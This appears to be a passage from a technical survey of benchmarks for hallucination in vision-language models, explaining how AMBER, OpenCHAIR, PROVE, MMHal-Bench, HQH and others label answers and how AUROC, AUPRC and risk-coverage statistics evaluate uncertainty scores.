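AMBER, a benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), has a longer list and a measure of omissions. Annotators marked all the visible objects in 1,004 images, including background such as carpet and floor, which gave 337 types of object. For each image, they also listed absent objects that a model might well imagine there. The model gets the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from the reply and keeps those on the overall list. If R is the set of objects it keeps, A the objects in the picture and H the tempting absent ones,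 the four measures are:

CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|

Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Hal = 1 if CHAIR is above zero, otherwise 0

Cog = |R ∩ H| / |R|

Suppose a picture has eight annotated objects, and a description mentions five objects from the list, four of which are in the picture. CHAIR is then 20%, Cover is 50% and Hal is 1. Cog is also 20% if the annotators listed the fifth object as tempting. AMBER averages each measure over the images, so a long description counts no more than a short one. With this averaging, the two captions of the woman on the phone would have a CHAIR of 17% instead of 20%.

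| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 67.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| CogVLM | 5.6% | 57.2% | 23.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6% | 63.0% | 65.3% |

In these results from 2023, GPT-4V had the lowest share of hallucinated objects, but more of its descriptions contained a hallucination than Qwen-VL's or CogVLM's. Its descriptions covered more of each picture, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

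AMBER still ignores any noun outside its list. It tests attributes and relations only with yes/no questions, because Wang and colleagues could not be sure that models would mention them in a description. Its noun extraction can also mistake the colour orange for the fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object.

OpenCHAIR, by Ben-Kish and colleagues, does not use a fixed list of objects. The language model Llama 2 generated captions in the style of COCO's but with more varied objects, and an image generator made a picture for each. People then removed the 3% of pairs that didn't match, which left about 5,000 images with 2,400 types of object. More than half of these types appear at most three times. To label a model's description of an image, a program extracts the concrete nouns, and a language model answers, for each noun, whether an image with the original caption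 contains that object. For the drumming child, it answers no for both the man and the guitar.

Ben-Kish and colleagues checked more than 400 object labels from each benchmark by hand. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and hallucinated objects. For captions from four models, balanced accuracy ranged from 93.0% to 94.5% for OpenCHAIR and from 77.4% to 89.9% for CHAIR. The two sets of labels came from different images, so the gap is only a rough comparison of the methods.

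OpenCHAIR can mislabel correct objects because its captions don't list everything the generator drew. If there is a window behind the drumming child and the caption leaves it out, a model's correct mention of the window may be labelled "hallucinated". In the version that *AdaIAT* (2026) uses, the language model can also answer "uncertain", and uncertain objects are excluded from the calculation. This probably removes some wrong labels, but it also means that an uncertainty score is tested only on the clearer cases.

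### PROVE and its scene graphs

A benchmark that checks attributes and relations needs a much fuller record of the picture. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark from DOCCI, a set of photographs with human-written captions averaging 136 words. A language model had converted each caption into a scene graph, a list of entities ("puppy"), attributes ("puppy, count, 4") and relations between entities. The graphs average about 41 entries.

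To build their benchmark, PROVE, Prabhu and colleagues gave each graph to GPT-4o, which wrote 10 to 15 questions with answers, and a short program for each question that looks up the answer in the graph. For a question about the colour of the planes on the concrete, the program finds the entity "planes" and returns its colour, "blue and white". The researchers discarded a question if its program failed (18.3%) or returned an answer different from GPT-4o's (9.8%). A further filter for trivial, ambiguous or duplicate questions removed about half of the rest, leaving 10,600 question-answer pairs. In a sample of 170 pairs, human annotators judged 98.2% of the answers correct.

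The programs check the benchmark's own answers. For the answers of the model under test, another language model turns each answer into graph entries, and two scores compare these with the record:

helpfulness = entries of the reference answer that the model's answer matches / all entries of the reference answer

truthfulness = entries of the model's answer that the caption's graph or the image supports / all entries of the model's answer

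Helpfulness excludes anything already stated in the question. Two entries match if their text embeddings, numerical representations of meaning, are similar enough. Suppose a model is asked how many puppies there are and answers "There are four labradoodle puppies". The reference answer, four, doesn't include the breed, and a judge model with only a short caption might mark the breed as unsupported. But the DOCCI caption mentions labradoodles, so all three entries (puppy, count, breed) are labelled true.

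GPT-4o scored 57.9% for helpfulness and 85.7% for truthfulness. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 50.5% and 87.3%, so it answered less of what was asked but made slightly fewer unsupported statements.

The scores are less dependable for a single answer. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness, and the truthfulness scores were 11% too high on average. In one example, GPT-4o read a pocket watch showing 8:30 as about 10:10, and LLaVA-1.5-7B read it as 12:00. These wrong answers scored 73.7 and 74.7 for helpfulness, while LLaVA's correct answer that a scene shows a sunny day scored 70.8. The wrong answers probably scored high because text embeddings place any two clock times close together. If a test of uncertainty scores used a single cut-off to turn these numbers into right and wrong labels, it could count the wrong watch readings as right and the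 correct sunny-day answer as wrong.

### Testing a score on single words

CHAIR computes a model's rates from labels on single words, which makes the labels useful for testing uncertainty scores. *MetaToken* (2024) and Song and colleagues both use them this way. Song and colleagues' score is based on attention, the weights a model gives to all earlier tokens, including the visual tokens, as it chooses its next word. They expected the weights to concentrate on the dog when the model writes "dog" and the picture contains one, and to scatter over the picture when it doesn't.

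The test had four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5-7B described 1,000 random photographs from COCO, and CHAIR's code labelled each object word in the descriptions as real or hallucinated.
2. A segmentation model divided each photograph into classes, such as sofa, dog and floor.
3. For each object word, a program added up the attention that fell on each class c, scaled the sums so that they total one, and computed their entropy, divided by its highest possible value for the number of classes |C|:

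   SAE = −(1 / log |C|) Σ p(c) log p(c)

4. The program multiplied 1 − SAE by M, the total attention on the image, to get a reliability score, R = M × (1 − SAE), and averaged R over the attention heads in the model's middle layers.

In a photograph with four classes, SAE is 0.42 if 85% of the attention on the image falls on the dog and 5% on each of the other three. It is 1 if the attention is spread evenly across the classes. The program adds up attention by class because a large object, such as a dog that fills half the picture, covers many visual tokens, and attention spread over all of them would otherwise look like doubt. If a word consists of several tokens, the program averages their scores.

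The AUROC was 0.766, slightly higher than the 0.749 for VAR, the best existing method, which also uses attention. The gain was also small for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, with 0.757 compared with 0.747.

Jana and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simpler measure. They sorted about 3,000 object words from 500 LLaVA captions into nine groups by how strongly the model attended to the image. In the group with the least attention, about 28% of the words named absent objects, compared with 9% to 12% in the other groups. But they note that attention to the image weakens as a text gets longer, and Wang and colleagues found that hallucinated objects appear mostly in the middle and later parts of descriptions. An attention score could therefore do fairly well just by giving later words lower confidence. Comparing words at the same position would show how much of the result does not depend on position.

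Word labels of this kind also restrict the conclusion to the 80 classes. A score that detects hallucinated benches has not been shown to detect hallucinated guitars, or a wrong colour given for a real phone.

### What the second statistic adds

Song and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which was 0.882 for their score and 0.880 for VAR. Both values are much higher than an AUROC of 0.77, but AUPRC depends on which label counts as the positive class.

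To compute the AUPRC, a program sorts the mentions from most to least likely to be positive and moves a cut-off down the list. At each cut-off, it computes precision and recall as for POPE, treating the mentions above the cut-off as the "yes" answers. The AUPRC is the average precision over all levels of recall. A random score gets an AUPRC about equal to the share of positives. If eight of ten mentions are real, that is 0.8 with "real" as the positive class and 0.2 with "hallucinated". The AUROC of a random score is 0.5 in both cases.

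Song and colleagues oriented all scores so that a higher value means "more likely real", which makes real objects the positive class. They do not give the share of real mentions in this test, but their other results suggest a range. In captions the same model wrote with standard decoding, CHAIR_i was 13.6%, so about 86% of the mentions were real, and the reported precision for the objects named was 75.8%. A random score would then have an AUPRC of roughly 0.76 to 0.86, not far below 0.882.

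The AUPRC depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. If the scores of real and hallucinated mentions follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is 0.766, and 76% of the mentions are real, then the AUPRC is roughly 0.90 for finding the real mentions but only about 0.5 for finding the hallucinated ones, which is the purpose of the score. *MetaToken* codes hallucinated mentions as 1 and real ones as 0, so an AUPRC computed with its coding would not be comparable with Song and colleagues' figure.

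### Splitting a medical report into claims

Many errors can't be traced to a single object word. A chest X-ray report might say that there is a small amount of fluid around the left lung and that the heart is normal in size. Either claim can be wrong on its own, and the first can be wrong about whether there is fluid, how much there is or which side it is on.

In *UniVRSE*, Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) score such reports claim by claim, extending their earlier method, VASE, from short answers to whole reports.

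1. A medical vision-language model writes a report on an X-ray.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, splits the report into atomic claims, each of which states one thing that can be checked separately.
3. DeepSeek-V3 writes a question for each claim, with the claim as the expected answer.
4. The medical model answers each question ten times at temperature 1 while small changes are made to the image, such as slight rotation. It also answers for copies with added noise.
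5. A program sorts the answers into groups by meaning, as for semantic entropy, which gives the group probabilities P for the original image and P′ for the noisy one.
6. The uncertainty score of the claim is the entropy of softmax(2P − P′), where softmax turns the numbers back into probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose the answers split 0.9 to 0.1 between "fluid" and "no fluid". Ordinary semantic entropy is 0.33, regardless of the answers for the noisy image. The new score is 0.62 if the split stays the same with the noise, and 0.45 if it changes to 0.5 to 0.5. The claim therefore gets a higher uncertainty when the answer may have come from the language prior than when it depended on what was visible.

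The labels come from a separate comparison with the radiologist's report. DeepSeek-V3 splits that report into facts and labels each of the model's claims as matched, hallucinated or extraneous. Liao and colleagues call this procedure ALFA. The table shows the AUROC over claims for three medical models on two chest X-ray datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | UniVRSE |
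|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpertPlus | MedGemma-4B | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| CheXpertPlus | LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| CheXpertPlus | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| IU-Xray | MedGemma-4B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| IU-Xray | LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| IU-Xray | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

UniVRSE was better than semantic entropy in all six cases, by 0.01 to 0.05. The choice of dataset and model made a much larger difference. On CheXpertPlus, none of the scores would be much help to a doctor deciding which claims to check.

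The labels are uncertain too. Liao and colleagues define a hallucinated claim as one that the reference contradicts or does not support, and an extraneous claim as one that adds information the reference does not mention. These definitions overlap, so if the model reports an old rib fracture that the radiologist didn't mention, the claim could fall into either class, and the fracture may well be there.

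Extraneous claims are common. Of MedGemma's claims on IU-Xray, 46% were matched, 10% hallucinated and 44% extraneous. Liao and colleagues use the hallucinated share as the label, which for a single claim is either 0 or 1. An extraneous claim therefore seems to count as not hallucinated, and nearly half of the claims with that label would be unconfirmed. When Liao and colleagues checked ALFA by hand, it was right for 99 of 100 answers about radiology images and 93 of 100 about pathology images, but these were answers to single questions, not reports.

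Like semantic entropy, the score applies to the question, not the claim. If the report mentions fluid but the model answers "no fluid" all ten times when asked directly, the uncertainty is low because the answers agree, even though they all contradict the claim.

### One label for a whole text

Almost all long reports would be labelled wrong if each report got a single right-or-wrong label, though this would be simpler than labelling each claim. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, a report with three claims has a 27% chance of containing an error, one with ten claims has a 65% chance, and one with thirty has a 96% chance. A report with one false claim out of twenty would also get the same label as a report with nineteen false claims.

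CHAIR scores show a similar effect. When Song and colleagues raised the limit on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions from 64 to 256 tokens, the share of object mentions that were hallucinated rose from 6.6% to 13.6%, and the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object rose from 21.3% to 47.9%. The second measure counts nearly half of the longer captions as wrong, although about six in seven object mentions in those longer captions are real.

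Reducing uncertainty to one number per text loses information in the same way. Suppose a report has ten claims of equal length. The token entropy is 0.1 in nine of them and 1.5 in the tenth, which is false. The mean is 0.24, slightly lower than for a correct report with an entropy of 0.25 throughout, so the mean ranks the two in the wrong order. The maximum would rank them correctly, though a harmless word choice can raise it too. In *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026) try to improve the mean by giving more weight to the tokens that depend most on the image. With a label for each claim, a test can compare the tenth claim's score directly with the other nine.

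Claim labels also don't capture omissions. If a report fails to mention a tumour, there is no claim about it to label or score. Claims from the same report are also not independent, because one false statement can lead to another. When Rohrbach and colleagues prevented a captioning model from naming an absent object, the words after it changed in 47.3% of cases. So a thousand claims from fifty reports are weaker evidence than a thousand claims from a thousand reports.

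An AUROC over all claims also mixes comparisons within a report with comparisons between reports. Suppose a score is high for every claim about a blurred X-ray and low for every claim about a sharp one. If most of the errors are in the reports on blurred images, the AUROC will be good, but a radiologist couldn't use the score to decide which sentence to doubt. Computing the AUROC within each report would test whether the score distinguishes wrong claims from correct ones in the same report.

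## Open answers labelled by people and judge models

A person can check any statement about a picture by looking at it, even if no object list, caption or expert report covers the point. So human labels can cover colours, positions and actions as well as objects. But labelling by hand takes a lot of time, so many benchmarks with open answers use a judge model instead, and people check only a sample of its labels.

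### 1,400 statements labelled by students

Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, collected human labels for statements taken from a model's own descriptions. (NTPs are next-token probabilities.)

1. Two versions of LLaVA wrote detailed descriptions of stock photographs.
2. The researchers read the descriptions and kept 350 that contained at least one hallucination.
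3. Annotators, a group of seven undergraduates, drew four short statements from each description, at least one of them false. From "There is also a handbag visible in the scene", for example, they took "There is a handbag." They also marked the passage that each statement came from.
4. They labelled each statement true or false. Absent objects, wrong attributes and misread relations all counted as hallucinations.

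Of the 1,400 statements, 42.9% were hallucinated. The selection guaranteed that at least 25% would be, and the annotators chose which statements to draw, so this figure is not LLaVA's error rate. Azachi and colleagues do not report agreement between annotators, so it is unclear how many labels a second person would have changed.

The labels were used to compare two kinds of score. The first, from a small statistical model trained on the token probabilities of the marked passage, had an AUROC of about 0.61. The second comes from showing a vision-language model the image and asking whether the statement is correct. Its AUROC was 0.63 with LLaVA and 0.76 with PaliGemma, which had not written the descriptions. Combining the two models' verdicts gave 0.77, and adding token probabilities did not improve on that.

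The dataset's design makes the test hard for scores based on token probabilities. Every description contains an error, so the test cannot reward a score for distinguishing descriptions with errors from those without. A marked passage is typically a whole sentence or clause. If the annotators drew a true statement and a false one from the same sentence, both have the same token probabilities, so the score cannot separate them.

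PaliGemma's result is meaningful only because people labelled the statements. If PaliGemma had labelled them itself, its score would have had an AUROC of 1 by construction.

### Wrong answers written by people

Hand-labelled answers become outdated when newer models replace the ones that wrote them. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could write the wrong answers instead. Its dataset, SHEEP, contains 18,400 answers from five vision-language models and 1,600 human-written ones, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. The questions come from two collections of difficult cases, such as false premises and pictures of three-legged cats.

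In each of four languages, fluent writers wrote deliberately wrong answers for 100 image-question pairs. Each answer had to contain one type of mistake, such as inventing something, describing a real object wrongly, misreading text or miscounting. A program translated these 400 answers into the other three languages, and people corrected the translations.

About twelve annotators per language, mostly university students, first practised on spare items. Each then labelled about 1,250 answers in a month. Three annotators read each answer, marked every hallucinated passage and labelled its type. Their instructions were to mark factual claims that cannot be verified from the image, but not expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like".

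Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on whether an answer contains a hallucination with a version of Krippendorff's alpha. With two classes, it reduces to

α = 1 − 2d

where d is the share of annotator pairs that disagree. If one of the three annotators dissents on 15% of the answers, two of the three pairs disagree on those answers, so d is 0.10 and α is 0.8.

They also measured whether two annotators marked the same words, by dividing the number of characters that both marked by the number that at least one of them marked. In one example, a model answered a question about a black sheep by saying it was grazing. All three annotators called this an invention, but one marked four short passages, another two longer ones and the third the whole answer. Their average overlap is 0.59, although they all agreed that there was an error and on its type.

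Agreement was highest on the human-written answers, lowest on randomly chosen model answers, and in between on answers that the model Gemma 3 had preselected as likely to contain particular types of error. Gemma 3 flagged many answers in which the annotators found nothing wrong, and it missed many hallucinations that they found in the random answers.

Agreement on human-written errors may be high partly because they are easier to spot. When Gemma 3 was asked to name the type of error, if any, it matched at least one annotator's label for 66% of the human-written answers, but for only 46% to 57% of the answers from each of the five models. The mix of error types could explain some of this gap, because the writers spread their mistakes evenly over the types and models do not.

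Other results suggest that human-written answers resemble models' answers more closely. Mickus and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess from the wording who had written an answer. In English, its F1 was 0.88 for human-written answers, 0.88 for Qwen3-VL's and 0.86 for Gemma 3's, so people's wording was about as distinctive as those two models'. The researchers also ran ten judge models on every group of answers. The judges' results on human-written answers correlated at 0.71 to 0.92 with their results on the five models' answers. These correlations were generally at least as high as those between the judges' results on different models' answers.

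Human-written errors are useful for comparing judges but much less suitable for testing uncertainty scores. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's own answers vary, while the label here applies to an answer the model never gave. Researchers can run the human text through a model to get token probabilities, as Mickus and colleagues did with LLaVA-NeXT, but a low probability may only mean that the model would have phrased the sentence differently.

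### What a judge model receives and returns

MMHal-Bench, which researchers still used in 2026, has 96 questions, one for each combination of eight question types and twelve object topics. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) wrote the questions for *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* and designed them to make an early LLaVA model hallucinate. One question asks whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, and LLaVA said yes even though there is no jam.

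Labelling an answer takes four steps:

1. The judge, originally GPT-4, receives instructions and five worked examples, followed by the names of objects in the image, the question, a human-written reference answer and the answer to be judged. It does not receive the image, because the public version of GPT-4 accepted only text at the time.
2. It writes a short explanation.
3. It returns a rating from 0 to 6. Ratings of 3 to 6 mean no hallucination, and ratings of 0 to 2 mean that there is one. Within each range, a more informative answer gets a higher rating.
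4. A program extracts the rating and labels the answer "hallucinated" if it is below 3.

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 94% of the answers from two models. But GPT-4 labelled 84% of one model's answers and 61% of the other's as hallucinated, so a judge that labelled every answer as hallucinated would have agreed with GPT-4 on about 72% of the answers.

A later check was less favourable. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) re-examined answers that had commonly won or lost in its own experiments and disagreed with the judge in about 20% of cases. The judge had passed some hallucinations and rejected some valid answers. The paper attributes these errors to the judge's text-only input and introduces a version in which GPT-4o also receives the image.

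It is unclear whether showing a judge model the image improves its judgments. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) withheld the image, citing earlier evidence that a language model with a detailed description can judge better than one with the picture. In the paper's own tests of vision-language models, 37% of GPT-4o's answers contained a hallucination. A judge that sees the image can therefore misread it, perhaps in the same way as the model it is judging. Without the image, though, a judge cannot check details that the reference leaves out.

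*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced GAVIE, a benchmark with no reference answers. GPT-4 receives text descriptions of the image's contents and gives the answer two scores from 0 to 10, one for accuracy and one for relevancy to the instruction. People don't have to write references, but the method doesn't set the score at which an answer counts as right. An answer with an accuracy of 6 would be labelled right with a cut-off of 5 but wrong with a cut-off of 7.

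The way a description is written can also affect a judge model's ratings. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), GPT-4o rated descriptions of 50 photographs on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers noticed that PAI, a method that strengthens a model's attention to the image, often made the model repeat itself, and that this repetition inflated GPT-4o's ratings for detail and for freedom from hallucination, so they added a fluency rating as a check. Jana and colleagues show a similarly repetitive caption, which describes a bathroom's sinks and then its toilets as "one on the left side and the other on the right side".

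The judge also varies between papers, so results on the same 96 MMHal-Bench questions can be based on labels from different procedures. Jana and colleagues use GPT-4o, while *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini and gives a score of 0 if the judge's reply does not contain exactly one valid rating. A formatting mistake by the judge can therefore put an answer in the worst class of hallucination.

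### Refusals, omissions and partly right answers

When the ratings are reduced to two classes, the dividing line falls between 2 ("very informative, with hallucination") and 3 ("not informative, no hallucination"). A detailed and mostly correct answer with one false detail therefore counts as wrong, while an answer that says almost nothing counts as correct. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well.

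Their worked examples show how this applies to omissions. One question asks where a photograph was taken, and the reference answer is an airport in Houston, Texas, inferred from a sign. The example answer says that the photograph shows an airport terminal entrance but does not reveal the exact location. Under the instructions, the judge should not count this as a hallucination, because a model may express uncertainty or leave out details. The example also accepts the terminal entrance, which the reference does not mention.

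Other benchmarks use different rules. In the comparison by Seifi and colleagues, the judge checks whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. In HQH, Yan and colleagues' own benchmark, an answer counts as hallucinated if its main point does not match the reference or if it adds a claim that contradicts the image. The table shows the labels that five invented replies to the Houston question should get if a judge follows each rule exactly.

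| Reply | Match in meaning | MMHal-Bench | HQH |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airport in Houston | right | right | right |
| An airport, but I can't tell which city | probably wrong | right | probably wrong |
| I can't tell where this is | wrong | right | wrong |
| An airport in Houston, with a dog by the sign (there is no dog) | right | wrong | wrong |
| A railway station in Houston | wrong | wrong | wrong |

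Only the first and last replies get the same label under all three rules. The refusal in the third row counts towards HQH's hallucination rate, and HallusionBench similarly counts unclear replies about an image as wrong.

Refusals matter for uncertainty scores because a model can refuse very consistently. For example, a test might have 50 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 10 refusals. Every wrong answer has a higher semantic entropy than every right one, and the refusals have the lowest entropy because the model refused in every sample. With the same answers and entropy values, the AUROC is 1 if refusals count as right and 0.8 if they count as wrong.

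Some replies are hard to label under any rule. Another MMHal-Bench question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle in the image has no rider. One model replied that the image showed only a parked motorcycle and did not provide enough information, but added that the rider could be a man or a woman. The reply described the motorcycle correctly without rejecting the premise that someone was riding it. A graded score can reflect this in a way that a binary label cannot.

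A model's average rating can improve while its share of hallucinated answers gets worse. When Sun and colleagues trained their larger model on human preferences, its average rating rose from 2.43 to 2.53, but its share of hallucinated answers also rose, from 55% to 57%. With 96 questions, the second increase is only about two answers, so it may well be due to chance.

### Testing the benchmarks themselves

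Yan and colleagues borrowed four standards from psychological testing and applied them to existing benchmarks, using 20 versions of nine open vision-language models.

- Repeatability: they ran each benchmark twice with different random seeds and computed the correlation between the models' two sets of results.
- Agreement between parallel versions: they reworded the prompts and computed the correlation between the original and reworded results.
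- Content validity: people checked a sample of the questions, and the measure is the share with a clear and correct reference.
- Criterion validity: people looked for hallucinations in a sample of the models' answers, and the measure is the correlation between their results and the benchmark's.

The table gives the three correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o was the judge wherever a benchmark needed one.

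| Benchmark | Repeated run | Parallel version | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.9996 | 0.356 | 0.963 |
| AMBER, yes/no questions | 0.999 | 0.364 | 0.932 |
| AMBER, descriptions | 0.938 | 0.533 | 0.877 |
| OpenCHAIR | 0.990 | 0.551 | 0.682 |
| MMHal-Bench | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.752 |
| GAVIE | 0.909 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| HQH | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.956 |

Yan and colleagues measured a content validity of 0.84 for POPE, which means they rejected 16% of their sample. Neuhaus and Hein later found a similar share of wrong or ambiguous labels (about 15%). Content validity was 0.90 for the yes/no part of AMBER, and the lowest value among existing benchmarks with open answers was 0.74.

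The yes/no benchmarks gave almost the same results when repeated but very different ones when reworded. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and its share of "yes" answers from 32.5% to 2.1%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the models' preference for one answer. However, their reworded version negates each question, which reverses the right answer, so a model that handles negation badly would also fail. They reworded the open questions only with synonymous phrasing. The gap between 0.36 and 0.88 therefore partly reflects a harsher change to the yes/no questions.

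The main problem with descriptions was their length, which varied with the wording of the prompt. With "Describe the image.", one version of InstructBLIP wrote 105 words on average, and 15.1% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated. With "Provide a description of the image.", it wrote 10 words on average, and the rate was 3.7%.

MMHal-Bench had the lowest repeatability. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the judge model, since language models may give similar answers different scores. The small number of questions probably contributes too, because a hallucination rate of 60% over 96 questions has a standard error of five percentage points. But GAVIE was only slightly more repeatable with 1,000 items, so the number of questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. InternLM-XComposer ranked second in one of GAVIE's two runs and outside the top five in the other.

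Yan and colleagues propose HQH as a remedy. It has 4,000 open questions, 500 for each of eight aspects such as colour, count and spatial relation. A language model wrote the questions from existing image annotations, and people removed the faulty ones. The judge decides whether the main answer matches the reference, then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. This replaces grading the answer on a scale.

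The split changes how models compare. GLM-4V-9B got the main answer wrong slightly less often than GPT-4o (32.1% against 33.0%), but it added about twice as many false claims. Overall, 42.2% of its answers contained a hallucination of either kind, compared with 37.0% of GPT-4o's.

HQH's high correlations support asking the judge narrower questions, but the comparison does not separate the effect of narrower judging from the effect of HQH's larger size. A test with 4,000 questions would be more repeatable than one with 96 even if the judge had not changed.

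All of these correlations also compare whole models, while a test of an uncertainty score needs a correct label for each answer. If a judge mislabels one in ten right answers and one in ten wrong answers from every model, it can still rank the models almost perfectly, but those errors can change which uncertainty score comes out best.

### When uncertainty selects the labels

Labelling is circular if a model's uncertainty helps decide which labels are used to test uncertainty scores. The benchmark *DIQ-H* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It consists of video sequences in which the researchers degraded some frames with blur, noise or compression to test whether a model's mistakes persist once the picture is clear again. In the paper's illustration, a model mistakes a red car for a blue truck in a degraded frame and still calls it a blue truck in the clear ones.

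To avoid the cost of human labels, a small model, Qwen-VL-7B, provides the reference answers:

1. It processes the same image K times while a program varies the blur and contrast and randomly switches off parts of the network.
2. The program measures how much the output distributions p differ between runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, which is zero for identical distributions, averaged over all pairs of runs:

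   U = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ D(pᵢ, pⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

3. If U is below a threshold, the answer becomes the reference. Otherwise, the program changes the settings and tries again.

An answer with a low U is stable but may still be wrong. In an invented example, Qwen-VL-7B gives stable answers to 70 of 100 questions, and 7 of these answers are wrong. If the program keeps only the stable answers as references, it drops 30 questions, probably including many hard ones, and keeps the 7 wrong answers. A tested model that makes the same 7 mistakes with low uncertainty is then marked right each time. The uncertainty score has failed in these cases, but the test counts them as successes. A model that correctly reports a red car could also be marked wrong if the reference is wrong.

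DIQ-H's labels were selected by uncertainty, but Lin and colleagues use them only to compare how often 16 models hallucinate, recover and stay consistent, so their study is not a circular test of an uncertainty score. Using these labels to test such a score would be circular, especially on a model related to Qwen-VL-7B. The problem would be greatest for VL-Uncertainty and other scores that rely on blurred images, because nearly the same quantity would help choose the labels and then be tested against them.

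The published results show no obvious advantage for related models. Qwen2-VL-7B had the second-highest hallucination rate of the 16, at 29.8%. Lin and colleagues also compared their labels with manually verified ones and report that the selection procedure improved accuracy by 15.3% on average. They do not say how many of the selected labels were still wrong, which anyone using the labels to test uncertainty scores would need to know.

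DIQ-H also uses uncertainty to choose its questions. It asks more questions about a colour, a movement or the type of an object when the system detects high uncertainty there, but it removes uncertain cases when it accepts answers. People could avoid both effects by labelling a random sample of questions chosen without regard to uncertainty, including those for which Qwen-VL-7B never gave a stable answer.

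## From labels to a verdict on a score

Once every answer has a correctness label and an uncertainty score, researchers can evaluate the score with several statistics, which measure different things. Five invented answers are enough to illustrate them all. Three are right, with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.4 and 0.8. The only error in the ranking is that the wrong answer at 0.4 has a lower uncertainty score than the right answer at 0.6.

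### How well a score orders the answers

AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer has a higher score than a right one, comes from counting pairs:

AUROC = (pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score + ½ × tied pairs) / (wrong answers × right answers)

The five answers form 2 × 3 = 6 pairs, and five of these are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Hanley and McNeil (1982) pointed out that the AUROC equals the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to compare two groups by rank. Their example was 109 CT images, 51 of them abnormal, rated on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The ratings give an AUROC of 0.89, with about a tenth of the pairs tied.

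The AUPRC summarizes what share of the checked answers are wrong as someone works down from the highest score. From the top, the five answers are wrong, right, wrong, right, right. Precision is 1 at the first wrong answer and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83. It equals the AUROC here by coincidence. If the right answers are the positive class instead, the AUPRC is 0.92.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put both statistics in the same form. Let F(t) be the share of right answers that score at least t, and S(t) the share of all answers that do. With wrong answers as the positive class, and t running over the scores of the wrong answers:

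AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of right answers) × average of F(t) / S(t)

S(t) is small near the top of the list, so dividing by it makes misplaced answers there lower the AUPRC more than those further down. Suppose one score puts the five answers in the order wrong, right, right, wrong, right, and another puts them in the order right, wrong, wrong, right, right. Both have an AUROC of 0.67, but the AUPRC is 0.75 for the first order and 0.58 for the second, which has a right answer at the top.

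Many papers recommend AUPRC over AUROC when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for the origin of this advice and found that papers often gave it without a citation or cited work that did not support it. They argue that the choice should depend on how people will use the score. If a reviewer only has time to check the ten most doubtful answers, AUPRC's extra weight on the top of the ranking makes sense. If nobody has decided on a use, there is no reason to count one wrongly ordered pair more than another. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and one class is rare.

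### How many questions a system can answer

A system with an uncertainty score can decline to answer when the score is too high. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, applied this idea to questions about images. For a threshold τ, the system gives every answer that scores τ or less:

coverage(τ) = answers given / all questions

risk(τ) = wrong answers given / answers given

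The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold. The table lists its points for the five answers.

| Answers given | Coverage | Risk | Wrong answers given / all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 40% | 40% |

Coverage at a risk limit is the largest coverage whose risk stays within the limit. At a limit of 20%, it is 0.4 here. It would be 0.6 if the score had ranked all three right answers first. A small change in the limit can change the coverage a lot. Raising it from 20% to 25% in this example doubles the coverage to 0.8. Ties make the jumps larger, because a threshold must accept all the answers with the same score or none of them.

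Even a perfect order has a ceiling. Suppose a model answers N questions with accuracy a, and the risk limit is r. The system first gives all aN right answers. It can then add w wrong ones until

w / (aN + w) = r, so w = r·aN / (1 − r)

The total is aN + w = aN / (1 − r), and the coverage is

ceiling = a / (1 − r), or 1 if a is at least 1 − r

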